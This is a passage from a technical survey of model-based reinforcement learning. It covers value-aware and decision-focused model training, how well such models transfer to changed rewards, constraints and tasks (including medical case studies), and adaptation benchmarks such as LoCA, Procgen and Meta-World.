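In a deterministic environment, the starting state and the actions determine everything that follows. When outcomes are random, a model that skips the observations in between can predict wrongly even with plenty of data. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka et al., 2020) showed that the skipped observations can act as hidden common causes, because they influence both the agent's later actions and its rewards.

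The delivery robot example shows how this happens. After Route A the hall is empty with probability 0.6, and running earns 11 in an empty hall and 1 in a crowded one. Suppose the recorded policy always runs when the hall is empty and runs one time in ten when it is crowded. In 100 trips, the robot runs through 60 empty halls and 4 crowded ones, and earns an average of $(60 \times 11 + 4 \times 1)/64$, or about 10.4, per run. A model given only the actions "Route A, then run" learns this figure, but a policy that always runs would average only 7.

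More trips would not correct the error, because 10.4 is the true average in the data. A model that first predicts the hall and then the reward in each hall gives the right answer, 7. MuZero's predictions depend on past and present observations and on later actions, but not on later observations, so its loss has the form that causes this problem. The environments used by He and colleagues could not reveal it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a model trained this way is not robust to a change in the policy that collected the data. Rezende and colleagues propose partial models that avoid the problem without having to predict whole observations.

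Random outcomes also expose a fault in the loss itself. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, studied models that draw the next state at random, as the environment does. The usual value-aware loss compares the value of one state $\hat{s}$ drawn from the model with the value of one recorded state $s'$. Since the two draws are independent, its average is

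$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V(\hat{s}) - V(s'))^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat{s})] - \mathbb{E}[V(s')]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[V(\hat{s})] + \mathrm{Var}[V(s')].$$

The designer wants to minimise the squared difference of the averages. The variance of $V(s')$ comes from the environment, so the model cannot change it, but the variance of $V(\hat{s})$ penalises the model for predicting varied outcomes. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, because minimising it can select a wrong model even when the correct one is available and the data are complete.

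In the hall example, let the model give the empty hall a probability $\hat{p}$ and use the values for running. The average loss is

$$100(0.6 - \hat{p})^2 + 100\,\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + 24 = 60 - 20\hat{p}.$$

The correct model, with $\hat{p} = 0.6$, has a loss of 48, but the loss is lowest, at 40, when $\hat{p} = 1$. Training therefore selects the model that always predicts an empty hall, even though the loss uses a function that distinguishes the two halls.

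As a correction, Voelcker and colleagues propose drawing several next states from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it from the loss. The example's loss then becomes $100(0.6 - \hat{p})^2 + 24$, which is lowest at the correct value, 0.6.

MuZero uses the same loss to train its value function, which causes another error that the correction does not fully remove. Even with a perfect model, the loss pairs an imagined empty hall with a recorded crowded one 40% of the time. Training then pulls the values of both halls towards their average of 7, so the agent can no longer tell them apart. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the value function separately, with a standard method that compares each state's value with what followed that state.

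These faults do not explain the errors that He and colleagues found, because the original MuZero predicts a single next latent state, and Voelcker and colleagues list such deterministic models as calibrated. They also prove that, under continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give the correct expected value in a random environment. In the hall example, such a model could predict a latent state worth 7, which matches neither hall. That state is enough to value running correctly, but it may not contain the probability of a crowd, which a new constraint would require.

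In tests of limited-capacity models on 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values, including against models fitted by likelihood, except when the environment was nearly deterministic. On harder simulated tasks, the correction clearly improved humanoid control when the same loss trained both the model and the value function, but it made less difference for a dog-like robot. All the agents in that main comparison also learned to predict their own latent states, and in further experiments humanoid control was poor without this extra loss.

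The small random problems each used one fixed policy, so they did not test whether a model trained with the corrected loss stays accurate under a different policy.

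## Simple decision-focused models tested on changed reward preferences

The tests of MuZero changed the policy and kept the reward fixed. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, changed the reward, with medical uses in mind. A hospital may model how a cancer responds to a drug while its doctors care mostly about shrinking the tumour, then want to reuse the model in palliative care, where the disease behaves the same way but side effects matter more.

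They write the reward as a weighted sum of competing goals. With two goals it is

$$R_w(s,a) = w R_1(s,a) + (1-w) R_2(s,a),$$

where $R_1$ might reward a smaller tumour and $R_2$ might penalise a high drug concentration. The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, is the reward preference. They also wanted models that a clinician can read, such as a linear equation. A model that simple can't describe a patient fully, so the training loss decides where its errors fall.

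### Training through the planner

Their decision-focused model has a more direct objective than a value-equivalent one. For model parameters $\theta$, a planner finds the policy $\pi^*(\theta,R)$ that is best inside the model. Training then adjusts $\theta$ to raise the return of that policy in the real environment $M$:

$$\max_{\theta} \; J_{M,R}\big(\pi^*(\theta,R)\big).$$

The gradient has to pass through the planner, so computing it requires finding how the optimal policy changes with $\theta$. Sharma and colleagues use implicit differentiation, which finds this change from the conditions that an optimal policy satisfies, without retracing the planner's steps.

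Unlike value equivalence, which requires the model to predict the right values, this objective requires only a good policy. The model's values can be wrong as long as the policy planned with it does well in reality. Two settings of $\theta$ that lead the planner to the same policy get exactly the same score, so many models tie for the best score on the training reward. Researchers call such a model non-identifiable. The tied models can behave quite differently once the reward changes, though earlier authors considered non-identifiability an advantage because it makes a good solution easier to find.

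### One parameter for two directions

In a small navigation task, an agent starts at (0, 0) and moves right or up at each step until either coordinate passes 25. A move right actually covers 1.5 units and a move up covers 5, but the model has a single step length for both directions, so it can't be right about both. The first reward is 5 per step while the horizontal position is at most 2.5 and −1 per step beyond that. The second reward grows with height up to 13, but above 13 the agent has gone over a cliff and gets −201 per step.

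Sharma and colleagues trained on the first reward alone ($w=1$) and tested preferences from $w=0.8$ to $w=1$. Only horizontal movement affects the training reward, so the decision-focused model learns a value near 1.5 and ignores the vertical error. The likelihood-trained model, fitted to random moves, learns 3.25, the average of 1.5 and 5.

| Shared step length | First move right (really to 1.5, limit 2.5) | Third move up (really from 10 to 15, limit 13) |
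|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (decision-focused) | predicts 1.5, correctly inside | predicts 11.5, wrongly inside |
| 3.25 (likelihood) | predicts 3.25, wrongly outside | predicts 13.25, correctly outside |

In the example, a first move to the right keeps the agent within the limit, and a second takes it to 3, which is outside it. If the planner starts from the agent's true position each time, it judges both moves correctly with any step length above 1 and up to 2.5, so all these values earn the same training reward.

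When $w$ is 0.8, the second reward adds about 23 per step at a height of 10 and subtracts about 40 above the cliff. A planner using the decision-focused model predicts that 11.5 is even better, so it moves the agent up, but the agent lands on 15 and no action moves it back down.

Avoiding the cliff requires a step length above 3, but judging the first move to the right correctly requires one of at most 2.5. The designer therefore has to accept one of the two mistakes. A value just above 3 does much less harm, since it only makes the agent give up one safe step to the right.

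### Averaging over the expected rewards

The robust version of the objective uses the ties. Among models that do well on the training preference $\bar{w}$, it looks for the one that does best on average over the preferences the designer expects later:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\left[J_{M,R_w}\big(\pi^*(\theta,R_w)\big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{M,R_{\bar{w}}}\big(\pi^*(\theta,R_{\bar{w}})\big) \ge \delta .$$

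Here $P$ is a distribution over preferences and $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable return on the training reward. Sharma and colleagues make $P$ uniform between two limits, arguing that a doctor can usually say which trade-offs are reasonable but not how likely each one is.

The algorithm plans a policy for each point on a grid over the range of reward preferences. It runs each policy in the true environment and averages the gradients, with extra weight on the training preference. Making that extra weight very large reduces the method to ordinary decision-focused training. A fast planner is important because every update involves many planning problems. A linear model allows a planner that finishes in under a second, while a deep Q-network takes hours.

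In the navigation task, the robust model came close to the best return that any one-number model can reach, and it lost almost no return on the training reward. The decision-focused model got much worse as $w$ moved away from 1. The likelihood-trained model transferred better than the decision-focused model, but not as well as the robust one. According to the table, the likelihood-trained model should also avoid the cliff, but by a margin of only 0.25. The experiment used an approximate planner, fitted Q-iteration, and its errors may have erased that margin.

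### What the theorem proves

Sharma and colleagues support the method with a theorem about action values. Let $Q^*_w(s,a)$ be the true value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards under preference $w$, and let $\hat{Q}_w$ be the same quantity in the model. Let $\epsilon_w$ be the model's largest error in a single value update. Then

$$|Q^*_w(s,a) - \hat{Q}_w(s,a)| \le \frac{\epsilon_w}{1-\gamma}.$$

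For the robust model, they apply this bound at every preference in the range. For the decision-focused model, they apply it only at the training preference and use another bound everywhere else:

$$|Q^*_w(s,a) - \hat{Q}_w(s,a)| \le \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$.

The proof of the second bound assumes that the model's next-state probabilities are as wrong as possible. It doesn't use the model's decision-focused training, so the bound holds equally for a likelihood-trained model or one with random parameters. All values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so they can't differ by more than that, and the theorem's bound is larger than this whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5. In the paper's test problem, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards up to 40, the theorem's bound is 3,600, but the largest possible error is 400.

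The theorem shows that decision-focused training gives no guarantee for rewards other than the training reward, but it doesn't show that the model fails on them. The first bound also applies to the decision-focused model at a new preference if someone measures $\epsilon_w$ there, and the exact error formula for value equivalence shows that the error may be zero. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a small $\epsilon_w$ for the robust model, because its training maximises average return and may leave large one-step errors when the model is simple.

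The better evidence is the error measured on a random problem with 20 states. For preferences above 0.8, a decision-focused model trained at a preference of 0.2 had a larger error than the maximum guaranteed for the robust model.

### Cancer treatment

The second test uses a simulator of brain tumours treated with temozolomide. The state consists of the diameters of three kinds of tumour tissue, the drug concentration and the time, and the only decision is whether to give a dose at each step. The true dynamics are a system of differential equations, and the learned model is linear. The preference for shrinking the tumour was 0.75 in training, with the remaining 0.25 on a penalty for drug concentration, and ranged from 0.5 to 1 in testing.

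The robust model earned higher returns than both alternatives on the changed rewards. For patients who tolerate only four to six doses, its policies shrank the tumour by about 35%, against about 20% for the decision-focused model. For patients who tolerate many doses, both reached about 50%. Several decision-focused models with about the same training return earned very different returns on the other preferences, so ties in training return matter outside toy problems. The robust model avoided this with little loss, keeping 95% of the decision-focused model's training return even with no minimum set on that return.

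The predictions are another matter. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the next state.

| Quantity | Likelihood | Decision-focused | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug concentration | 0.142 | 3.936 | 1.699 |
| Proliferating tissue | 0.873 | 3.476 | 2.358 |
| Quiescent tissue | 6.804 | 7.527 | 7.412 |
| Damaged quiescent tissue | 5.193 | 5.917 | 5.298 |

The likelihood-trained model learned that 76% of the drug remains after each step and that a dose adds 0.76. With those values, the concentration in a patient who gets a dose at every step approaches $0.76/(1-0.76)$, or about 3.2. The decision-focused model's typical error is larger than 3.2, even though concentration was part of its training reward.

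The errors are useful for planning. The robust model predicts too high a concentration late in treatment or when much of the drug is already present, so its planner holds back doses when the penalty is heavy. The decision-focused model has the opposite bias over time, and its planner doses more aggressively. In effect, the robust model's errors in predicting the drug concentration make up for what a linear equation can't express about the tumour.

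This tradeoff makes the robust model good for choosing doses but bad for checking them. If a hospital required the concentration to stay below 2, the model's error of 1.7 would make it almost useless for checking whether a dose met that limit. The likelihood-trained model could check the limit because it predicts concentration well, although its policies were poor.

### Low blood pressure in intensive care

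The third test uses patient records instead of a simulator. Sharma and colleagues took the records from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, and kept stays of at least 24 hours with at least seven low blood-pressure readings in the first 72 hours. They split the resulting 5,939 stays into 2,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 2,439 for testing. They sorted blood pressure, oxygenation, consciousness and creatinine (a marker of kidney function) into levels, which gives 24 states. The four actions are giving a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), extra fluid, both or neither. The first reward is based on blood pressure and creatinine, and the second on oxygenation and consciousness. Training used only the first reward.

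The model is a table of transition probabilities between 24 states. The table can hold any probabilities, but it is restricted by what the states include. In the records, the next blood-pressure level also depends on how sick the patient was one step earlier, which the states leave out.

To score a policy without trying it on patients, the researchers reweighted the recorded stays according to how likely the policy was to make the choices the clinicians made. Suppose clinicians gave a drug half the time in some state and the policy always gives it. If they gave the drug during a stay, the stay's weight doubles at that step, and if they didn't, its weight becomes zero.

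The robust model again transferred best. The decision-focused model lost much of its return away from the training preference, while the likelihood-trained model had a steadier but consistently low return. Both decision-focused models also beat the likelihood-trained one in two patient groups with their own preferences. These were comatose patients, for whom the preference was moved to 0.25, which favours consciousness, and patients with acute low blood pressure.

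These returns are estimates, and the comparison favours the two decision-focused methods because their training maximised an estimate of the same kind. The researchers also barred every policy from actions that made up less than 3% of the recorded choices. This is sensible for patients, but the study therefore provides no evidence about rarely used treatments, which a counterfactual check would need to cover. To make up for the missing history, the robust model learned some transitions in the opposite direction to the recorded averages, so a doctor who read the table as a description of patients would be misled.

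### How far these results reach

The robust model performed best in all three domains, while the order of the other two varied. Likelihood training transferred better than decision-focused training in the synthetic tests, as one would expect if decision-focused models overfit the reward they were trained on. But likelihood training led to poor policies in the cancer simulator and did worse than decision-focused training in both groups of intensive-care patients. The case that likelihood training is safer under a new reward is therefore weak when the model is very simple.

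These results depend on the model being too simple for its environment. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of a decision-aware loss shrank as the network grew.

The robust model was also trained with information that its rivals lacked. Its training covered the range of preferences from which the test preferences came, so the experiments show that a model can work for many rewards known in advance, but not that it can work for an unexpected one. In the first two domains, the training procedure could also run any policy in the true simulator. A designer with a simulator and a list of preferences could instead compute a policy for each preference. The model's added benefit is that it is small, readable and still works when the simulator is no longer available.

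Sharma and colleagues left an obvious baseline out of their comparison, an earlier method called POPCORN that maximises likelihood while requiring a good return on the training reward. They argue that POPCORN would not generalise to very different rewards.

Safety rules are harder to handle than changed preferences, because a safety rule is a limit rather than a weight. Miryoosefi and Jin's algorithm meets limits on expected totals by adjusting such weights, so a model that is robust over a wide enough range of weights could supply candidate policies for a new limit. Someone would still have to check which candidates meet the limit, and the model predicts concentration too poorly to be used for that. A rule that something must never happen may not correspond to any finite weight.

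### Optimisation problems whose constraints change

Research on predict-then-optimise problems has directly tested changed constraints. In these problems, a model predicts quantities such as travel costs, and a solver uses them to choose the best decision. There is one decision and no sequence of states, so the predictor isn't a world model, but it raises the same question of whether decision-focused training makes a model brittle when constraints change. The standard loss is the squared prediction error, while the decision-focused loss is regret, the extra cost of acting on the predictions instead of the true values.

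Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, worked out which errors regret ignores. Let $c$ be the true costs and $\hat{c}$ the predicted ones. Let $J$ be a matrix with one row for each constraint that binds at the chosen decision, and let $H$ describe the curvature of the objective. Under standard conditions, the gradient of regret is

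$$P_H(\hat{c}-c), \qquad P_H = H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^{\top}(JH^{-1}J^{\top})^{-1}JH^{-1}.$$

Multiplying out gives $P_H J^{\top} = 0$, so any error of the form $J^{\top}v$ produces no training signal. The constraints determine which errors have this form. If they change, errors that produced no signal during training can start to matter.

Suppose a robot works in a square building with one corridor along each side. During training it always travels from the north-west corner to the south-east corner. The true costs of the north, east, west and south corridors are 2, 4, 3 and 5. A predictor estimates them as 5, 1, 3 and 5, which is 3 too high for the north corridor and 3 too low for the east one. The errors cancel because the robot's training route uses either both of these corridors or neither.

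| Trip | Route | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west to south-east | north, then east | 6 | 6 |
| North-west to south-east | west, then south | 8 | 8 |
| South-west to north-east | west, then north | 5 | 8 |
| South-west to north-east | south, then east | 9 | 6 |

The predictor has zero regret on the first trip. On the second, it sends the robot along a route that costs 9 when one that costs 5 is available.

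Lee and colleagues ran this kind of test on a grid of 25 nodes. They used linear models to predict costs, although the true costs were an eighth-degree polynomial in the inputs. They also tested a knapsack problem, choosing among 100 items under a weight limit. They trained with a limit of half the total weight, then changed the limit. SPO+ and LAVA are earlier decision-focused methods, and PEAR is their own method. The figures are regret as a percentage of the best achievable total.

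| Training loss | Path, original direction | Path, new direction | Knapsack, original limit (50%) | Knapsack, 30% | Knapsack, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.4 | 14.0 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| LAVA | 6.2 | 123.4 | 1.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| PEAR | 4.2 | 21.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

On the path problem, the new direction reverses the ranking. Squared error improves little but goes from worst to best because the decision-focused predictors do much worse. On the knapsack, PEAR stays ahead at every limit, but the other two do worse than squared error at 90%. Putting the items in the right order of value still helps when the limit is tighter or looser, so much of what the predictors learned carries over.

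The third test used share portfolios. Training allowed only positive holdings, so the forecast for a share the solver didn't buy could be badly wrong without any effect. The test then allowed bets against shares, which made those forecasts matter. PEAR had lower regret than squared error under the original rule (85% against 91%) but higher regret when the portfolio could bet up to its whole value against a single share (153% against 138%). None of these predictors was good, and a regret above 100% is larger than the best achievable objective.

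For path and knapsack problems, PEAR adds back a little of the error component that regret ignores. That may be why it degraded less than the other decision-focused methods, but the researchers didn't test this under changed constraints.

Mixing the two kinds of loss also worked in a dynamic setting. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) trained digital twins, world models of particular real systems, with 90% of the weight on likelihood and 10% on ranking candidate policies correctly. In a cancer simulator, the twin learned from five treatment plans and then ranked 11 new ones. Choosing the plan it ranked highest lost 49 in reward, against 96 for a twin trained on likelihood alone, although the difference is slightly under two standard errors. On the original five plans, the mixed loss raised squared prediction error by only 2%. The reward function never changed, so this is evidence about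 new policies only.

They prove that a likelihood-trained model of limited capacity ranks some pair of policies wrongly under some reward. Suppose an action leads to an outcome with probability 0.4, but the model predicts 0.3. If that outcome has a reward of 1 and a second action always gives a reward of 0.35, the first action is better, but the model prefers the second. The proof needs only one wrong probability, so it applies whatever the training loss, including to the decision-focused twins in the same paper.

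One response is to keep training. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025), Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues note that existing studies assume a fixed objective. They give algorithms that update the predictor as the objective and the data change, with bounds on accumulated regret, and these beat two standard methods on a knapsack problem. This helps when feedback keeps arriving and early mistakes are tolerable, which is rarely true of a safety constraint.

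Another option is to check before reuse whether the old and new tasks are close enough, but similarity between their data is a poor guide. In *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?*, Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues (2024) took decision-focused models from two source tasks and applied them unchanged to a third. The two source datasets were equally far from the target by a standard measure, yet one model had zero regret on the target and the other had a regret of almost 4. A distance measure that also compares decisions was better at predicting transfer in their three test problems, but computing it requires examples from the new task with known outcomes.

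## Deep model-based agents tested on changed rewards and new tasks

Sharma and colleagues gave their planner each new reward as a formula. In practice, an agent often has to discover the change itself, by finding that one place gives less reward than before, and then work out how this affects its choices everywhere else. An agent with a good world model should do this easily, since the dynamics are the same and only one reward value is different.

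### The Local Change Adaptation test

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this idea into a test called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). They modelled it on neuroscience experiments for finding out whether a rodent or person plans ahead or acts from habit.

The environment has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. In task A, the reward is 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2. In task B, the reward for T1 drops to 1 and the reward for T2 stays at 2. All other rewards are zero. The agent can enter a zone around T1 but cannot leave it, so an agent that starts inside the zone never sees the rest of the environment.

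The agent first trains on task A, starting from anywhere in the environment, until its learning has settled. The reward then switches to task B without any signal, and the agent trains only from starting points inside the zone, where it can learn that T1 now gives a reward of 1. The experimenter then places the agent outside the zone and checks whether it heads for T2.

The small change in reward reverses almost every decision. An agent that is $d_1$ steps from T1 and $d_2$ steps from T2 prefers T1 in task A when $4\gamma^{d_1} > 2\gamma^{d_2}$, or

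$$d_1 - d_2 < \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

Van Seijen and colleagues first used a 25 by 4 grid with $\gamma = 0.97$, which makes the right-hand side about 22.8. The agent should therefore walk to T1 from nearly every cell in task A. By the same calculation with the goals swapped, it should walk to T2 from nearly every cell outside the zone in task B.

To score an agent, they let it train on task B across the whole environment and tested it at regular intervals. If $f_i$ is the share of test runs that reach T2 in time at check $i$, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between checks, the regret is $\sum_i (1-f_i)\Delta$. A regret of 2,000 is equivalent to failing every test run for 2,000 training steps, and an agent that succeeds in every test run from the start has a regret of zero.

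A simple method that estimates a transition table and plans over all of it scored zero, even when the researchers added an irrelevant random variable that made the state space five times larger. The variable did not harm adaptation, although it made learning a single task from scratch more than four times as hard. Decision-aware training mainly aims to avoid modeling such irrelevant detail, but in this test that would not have helped the agent reuse its model.

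Models that predict several steps at once did much worse. Given a state and an action, such a model predicts where the agent will be $n$ steps later if it follows its usual policy after that action.

| Steps predicted at once | Regret when learning task B from scratch | Regret in the adaptation test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Longer predictions make learning a single task faster, but they also make the model depend on the old policy. Suppose the agent has learned to walk right, towards T1. Given a step to the left, a two-step model predicts that the agent will then take its habitual step right and return to where it started. Planning with this model therefore doesn't reveal that two steps to the left would bring the agent closer to T2.

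Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test by no longer measuring how long recovery takes, because nearly any agent recovers once it can train on the whole environment again. They count an agent as adaptive if, after training only inside the zone, its average return from starting points across the whole environment is close to the best possible.

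They compared three methods on the same grid, now with a 25% chance that a move goes in a random direction. Each method learns a table of transitions and rewards, and after every step it updates the stored value of one state.

| Steps the model predicts | State whose value it updates | Learns task A | Adapts to task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | chosen at random | yes | yes |
| 1 | the agent's current state | yes | no |
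| 2 | chosen at random | yes | no |

All three learned task A about equally fast, so a test on that task alone would not have told them apart. The method that updates only the current state fails because the agent never leaves the zone during retraining, so the values outside it stay as they were in task A. The two-step model fails because its predictions outside the zone still assume the old policy. Wan and colleagues call these the first two of four failure modes. In task B, agents using either method mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing, while an agent without a model kept walking to T1 and collected a reward of 1.

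### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The hilltop was one terminal state, T1, and they added a second, T2, which the cart reaches by coming almost to rest at the bottom. MuZero's best regret was 2,240, lower than the 7,300 of a standard model-free method but well above the zero that a good planner with an accurate model would score.

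The result depended on how widely MuZero searched. Its search mixes random noise into the prior probabilities of the first action, so that it tries actions the policy would neglect. Raising the share of noise from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the regret from 5,930 to 2,240, but at 0.6 or more the agent failed to learn the right policy. Training the model on five imagined steps instead of three helped it learn task B from scratch but did not improve adaptation.

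Wan and colleagues trace part of MuZero's weakness to its value function, which it updates only for states in its recorded play. Search can't make up for this in Mountain Car, where the goals are 80 to 120 steps away and 50 simulations build a tree at most 50 steps deep, so every plan ends in a stored value. During retraining, MuZero visits only the zone, and the values elsewhere still reflect task A. Because MuZero would have this problem even with a perfect model, its failure is weak evidence about whether value-based training was to blame.

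The next two agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, help to answer that question because they train their latent states to reconstruct camera images as well as to predict rewards. PlaNet then searches for good action sequences in the latent space, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined trajectories. PlaNet could not solve Mountain Car, probably because the goals are too far away, so Wan and colleagues used a simulated two-jointed arm that has to hold its tip over one of two targets. A one-way zone surrounds one target, and the agents see only 64-by-64-pixel images.

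Neither agent adapted. Both learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, which the researchers handled in two ways. When they kept all the old records, those from task A outnumbered the new ones for a long time, and the model kept predicting too high a reward for T1. When they emptied the buffer at the switch and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour, the model learned the right reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. These are the other two failure modes: interference from old data, and catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it had learned about situations absent from its recent training.

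Training to predict observations therefore doesn't by itself make an agent adaptable. PlaNet and DreamerV2 use neural networks to learn both the dynamics and the reward function from the same stored experience, and accurate predictions of the arm's movement are of little use if the predicted reward for each target is wrong.

Wan and colleagues also built a method that avoids all four failure modes. It uses a linear model with sparse features, so learning about one state hardly changes its predictions for others, and it updates values for recently visited states, not just the current one. On Mountain Car it came close to the best possible return in task B, even when actions had random outcomes. A version with neural networks did not, at any buffer size they tried.

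### Repairing the data instead of the loss

A replay buffer that drops old records selectively avoids both interference and forgetting. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) first train a network on random behaviour to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other. When a new record arrives and its neighbourhood is already full, the buffer drops the oldest record in that neighbourhood instead of the oldest one overall. New records near T1 then replace old ones near T1, and the records of T2 remain.

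With this buffer, a neural-network agent adapted on Mountain Car while storing about 30,000 records. With an ordinary buffer, it failed to adapt even when it stored all 4.5 million. On a small grid seen as an image, the agent adapted for a while with the two largest ordinary buffers, but its performance fell again as old records dropped out.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences instead of single steps, so they needed a slightly different buffer. It keeps old sequences but deletes their outdated reward labels, so the dynamics model can still learn from them. With this buffer, both agents came close to the best possible return in task B. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 for T1, whereas with a large ordinary buffer it had predicted about 2.5.

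These agents kept their reconstruction loss, so their earlier failure came from their training data. The researchers did not try the new buffer with MuZero or any other value-trained agent. The buffer might correct MuZero's reward predictions, but the agent would still need to update its values for states outside the zone.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, narrowed the cause further. Their agent groups states by the rewards they gave during early exploration and learns a separate reward predictor for each group. In every run, the three groups were T1, T2 and everything else. When a reward in one group looks unusual, the agent discards that group's old records and retrains its reward predictor while keeping the rest of the model frozen.

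This agent adapted much faster than the one with local forgetting, and used about as much memory and time as an ordinary agent. It kept this lead in harder versions of the test, which added random noise to the rewards or a zone that becomes slippery when the reward changes. The frozen parts include the encoder and the latent dynamics, so what the agent had learned about the world during task A was good enough for task B, and only its knowledge of the reward needed correcting.

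Both repairs work under favourable conditions. A random policy can reach every part of these environments, and the arm needs only about 25 actions to reach a target. Grouping states by reward also works poorly when new hazards appear. If a cleaning robot's owner added a penalty to a corner that used to give zero reward, the robot would discard its reward records for every other place that gives zero reward.

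An agent can also avoid forgetting by storing everything or by keeping a separate model for each task, but Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that storage, model size or computation then keeps growing. They list ten desirable properties for an agent that learns throughout its life, including transferring knowledge to new rewards and continually revising its world model. They know of no published test in which one agent shows all ten.

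An agent passes this test by going to T1 many times and collecting the reduced reward. To learn a new safety constraint from its cost signal in the same way, the agent would have to break the constraint repeatedly, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

### New levels and new tasks

The agents in the adaptation test had learned both goals before the reward changed, whereas Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, studied how MuZero performs in situations it had not encountered. They also added three self-supervised losses, which train the model on the structure of the observations instead of on rewards. The first trains it to reconstruct the image, the second (contrastive) to identify which later observation follows from the current one, and the third (self-prediction) to predict its own future latent states.

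To test agents on new levels, they used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The layout and appearance change between levels, while the rules and rewards stay nearly the same. Each agent trained on 500 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, the highest possible.

| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, without a model | 0.36 |
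| Q-learning with a value-equivalent model used only in training | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with reconstruction | 0.57 |
| MuZero with the contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero with self-prediction | 0.64 |

The Q-learning agent shared MuZero's code, network and replay method, so the comparison isolates the effect of the model and the planning fairly well. However, each agent collected its own data, and a better agent sees more of each game.

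The extra losses barely helped when the agents trained on only 10 levels, but helped a lot with 100 or more. Among agents that did equally well in training, those trained with the extra losses also scored better on new levels. The researchers decoded the latent states into images to see what they contained. In Chaser, a maze game with enemies, plain MuZero's latent state five steps ahead no longer showed exactly where the player's character was, while the version trained with reconstruction still did. The character's position is clearly relevant to the reward, so reward-based training can lose even information that its own task needs. A collision check would also need the character's position.

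The results were different on new tasks. Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing or picking up an object. Its ML-10 and ML-45 benchmarks train an agent on 10 or 45 of them and test it on others. The agents trained from camera images for 50 million steps, and the researchers also fine-tuned them on the test tasks for another 10 million. The table gives success rates in per cent.

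| Benchmark | Test | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-10 | Training tasks | 85.2 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| ML-10 | New tasks, no further training | 6.8 | 26.5 | 25.0 |
| ML-10 | New tasks, after fine-tuning | 80.1 | 94.1 | 97.5 |
| ML-45 | Training tasks | 55.9 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| ML-45 | New tasks, no further training | 10.8 | 17.7 | 18.5 |
| ML-45 | New tasks, after fine-tuning | 78.1 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

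MuZero scored 97.6% on its training tasks but 26.5% on new ones, and adding reconstruction made almost no difference. The agents with reconstruction ended slightly ahead after fine-tuning, but they did not learn the new tasks any faster overall. Pre-trained agents learned faster than agents that started from scratch, so some of what they had learned transferred.

Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The training data cover mainly what the old tasks required. The model also learns from signals specific to those tasks and may over-represent the features that matter to them, so value-equivalent models may suit new tasks poorly. The agent also has to discover the new reward, even if it already knows the dynamics, and it remembers only the last 15 frames.

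Their results give little support to the conjecture about value equivalence. If the value-based loss were the main obstacle, adding reconstruction should have helped, as it did on Procgen. Narrow data could explain why it didn't, and so could the unknown reward, because even a perfect dynamics model doesn't determine whether the robot should push the object or pick it up. A fair test of the loss would use broad data and give the agent the new reward.

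### Exploring before the reward is known

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) meets both conditions. Its agents explore without a task, driven by signals such as curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching states that its model predicts badly. The researchers use task rewards to train a separate reward predictor, but never the world model. After exploration, they train a new policy entirely inside the model and test it without any practice on the task.

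Three kinds of model shared the same recurrent dynamics and method for training policies. DreamerV3 reconstructs each observation, NE-Dreamer predicts the encoder's output at the next step, and R2-Dreamer makes the latent state match the encoder's current output while discouraging redundant features. The models were combined with 24 exploration signals.

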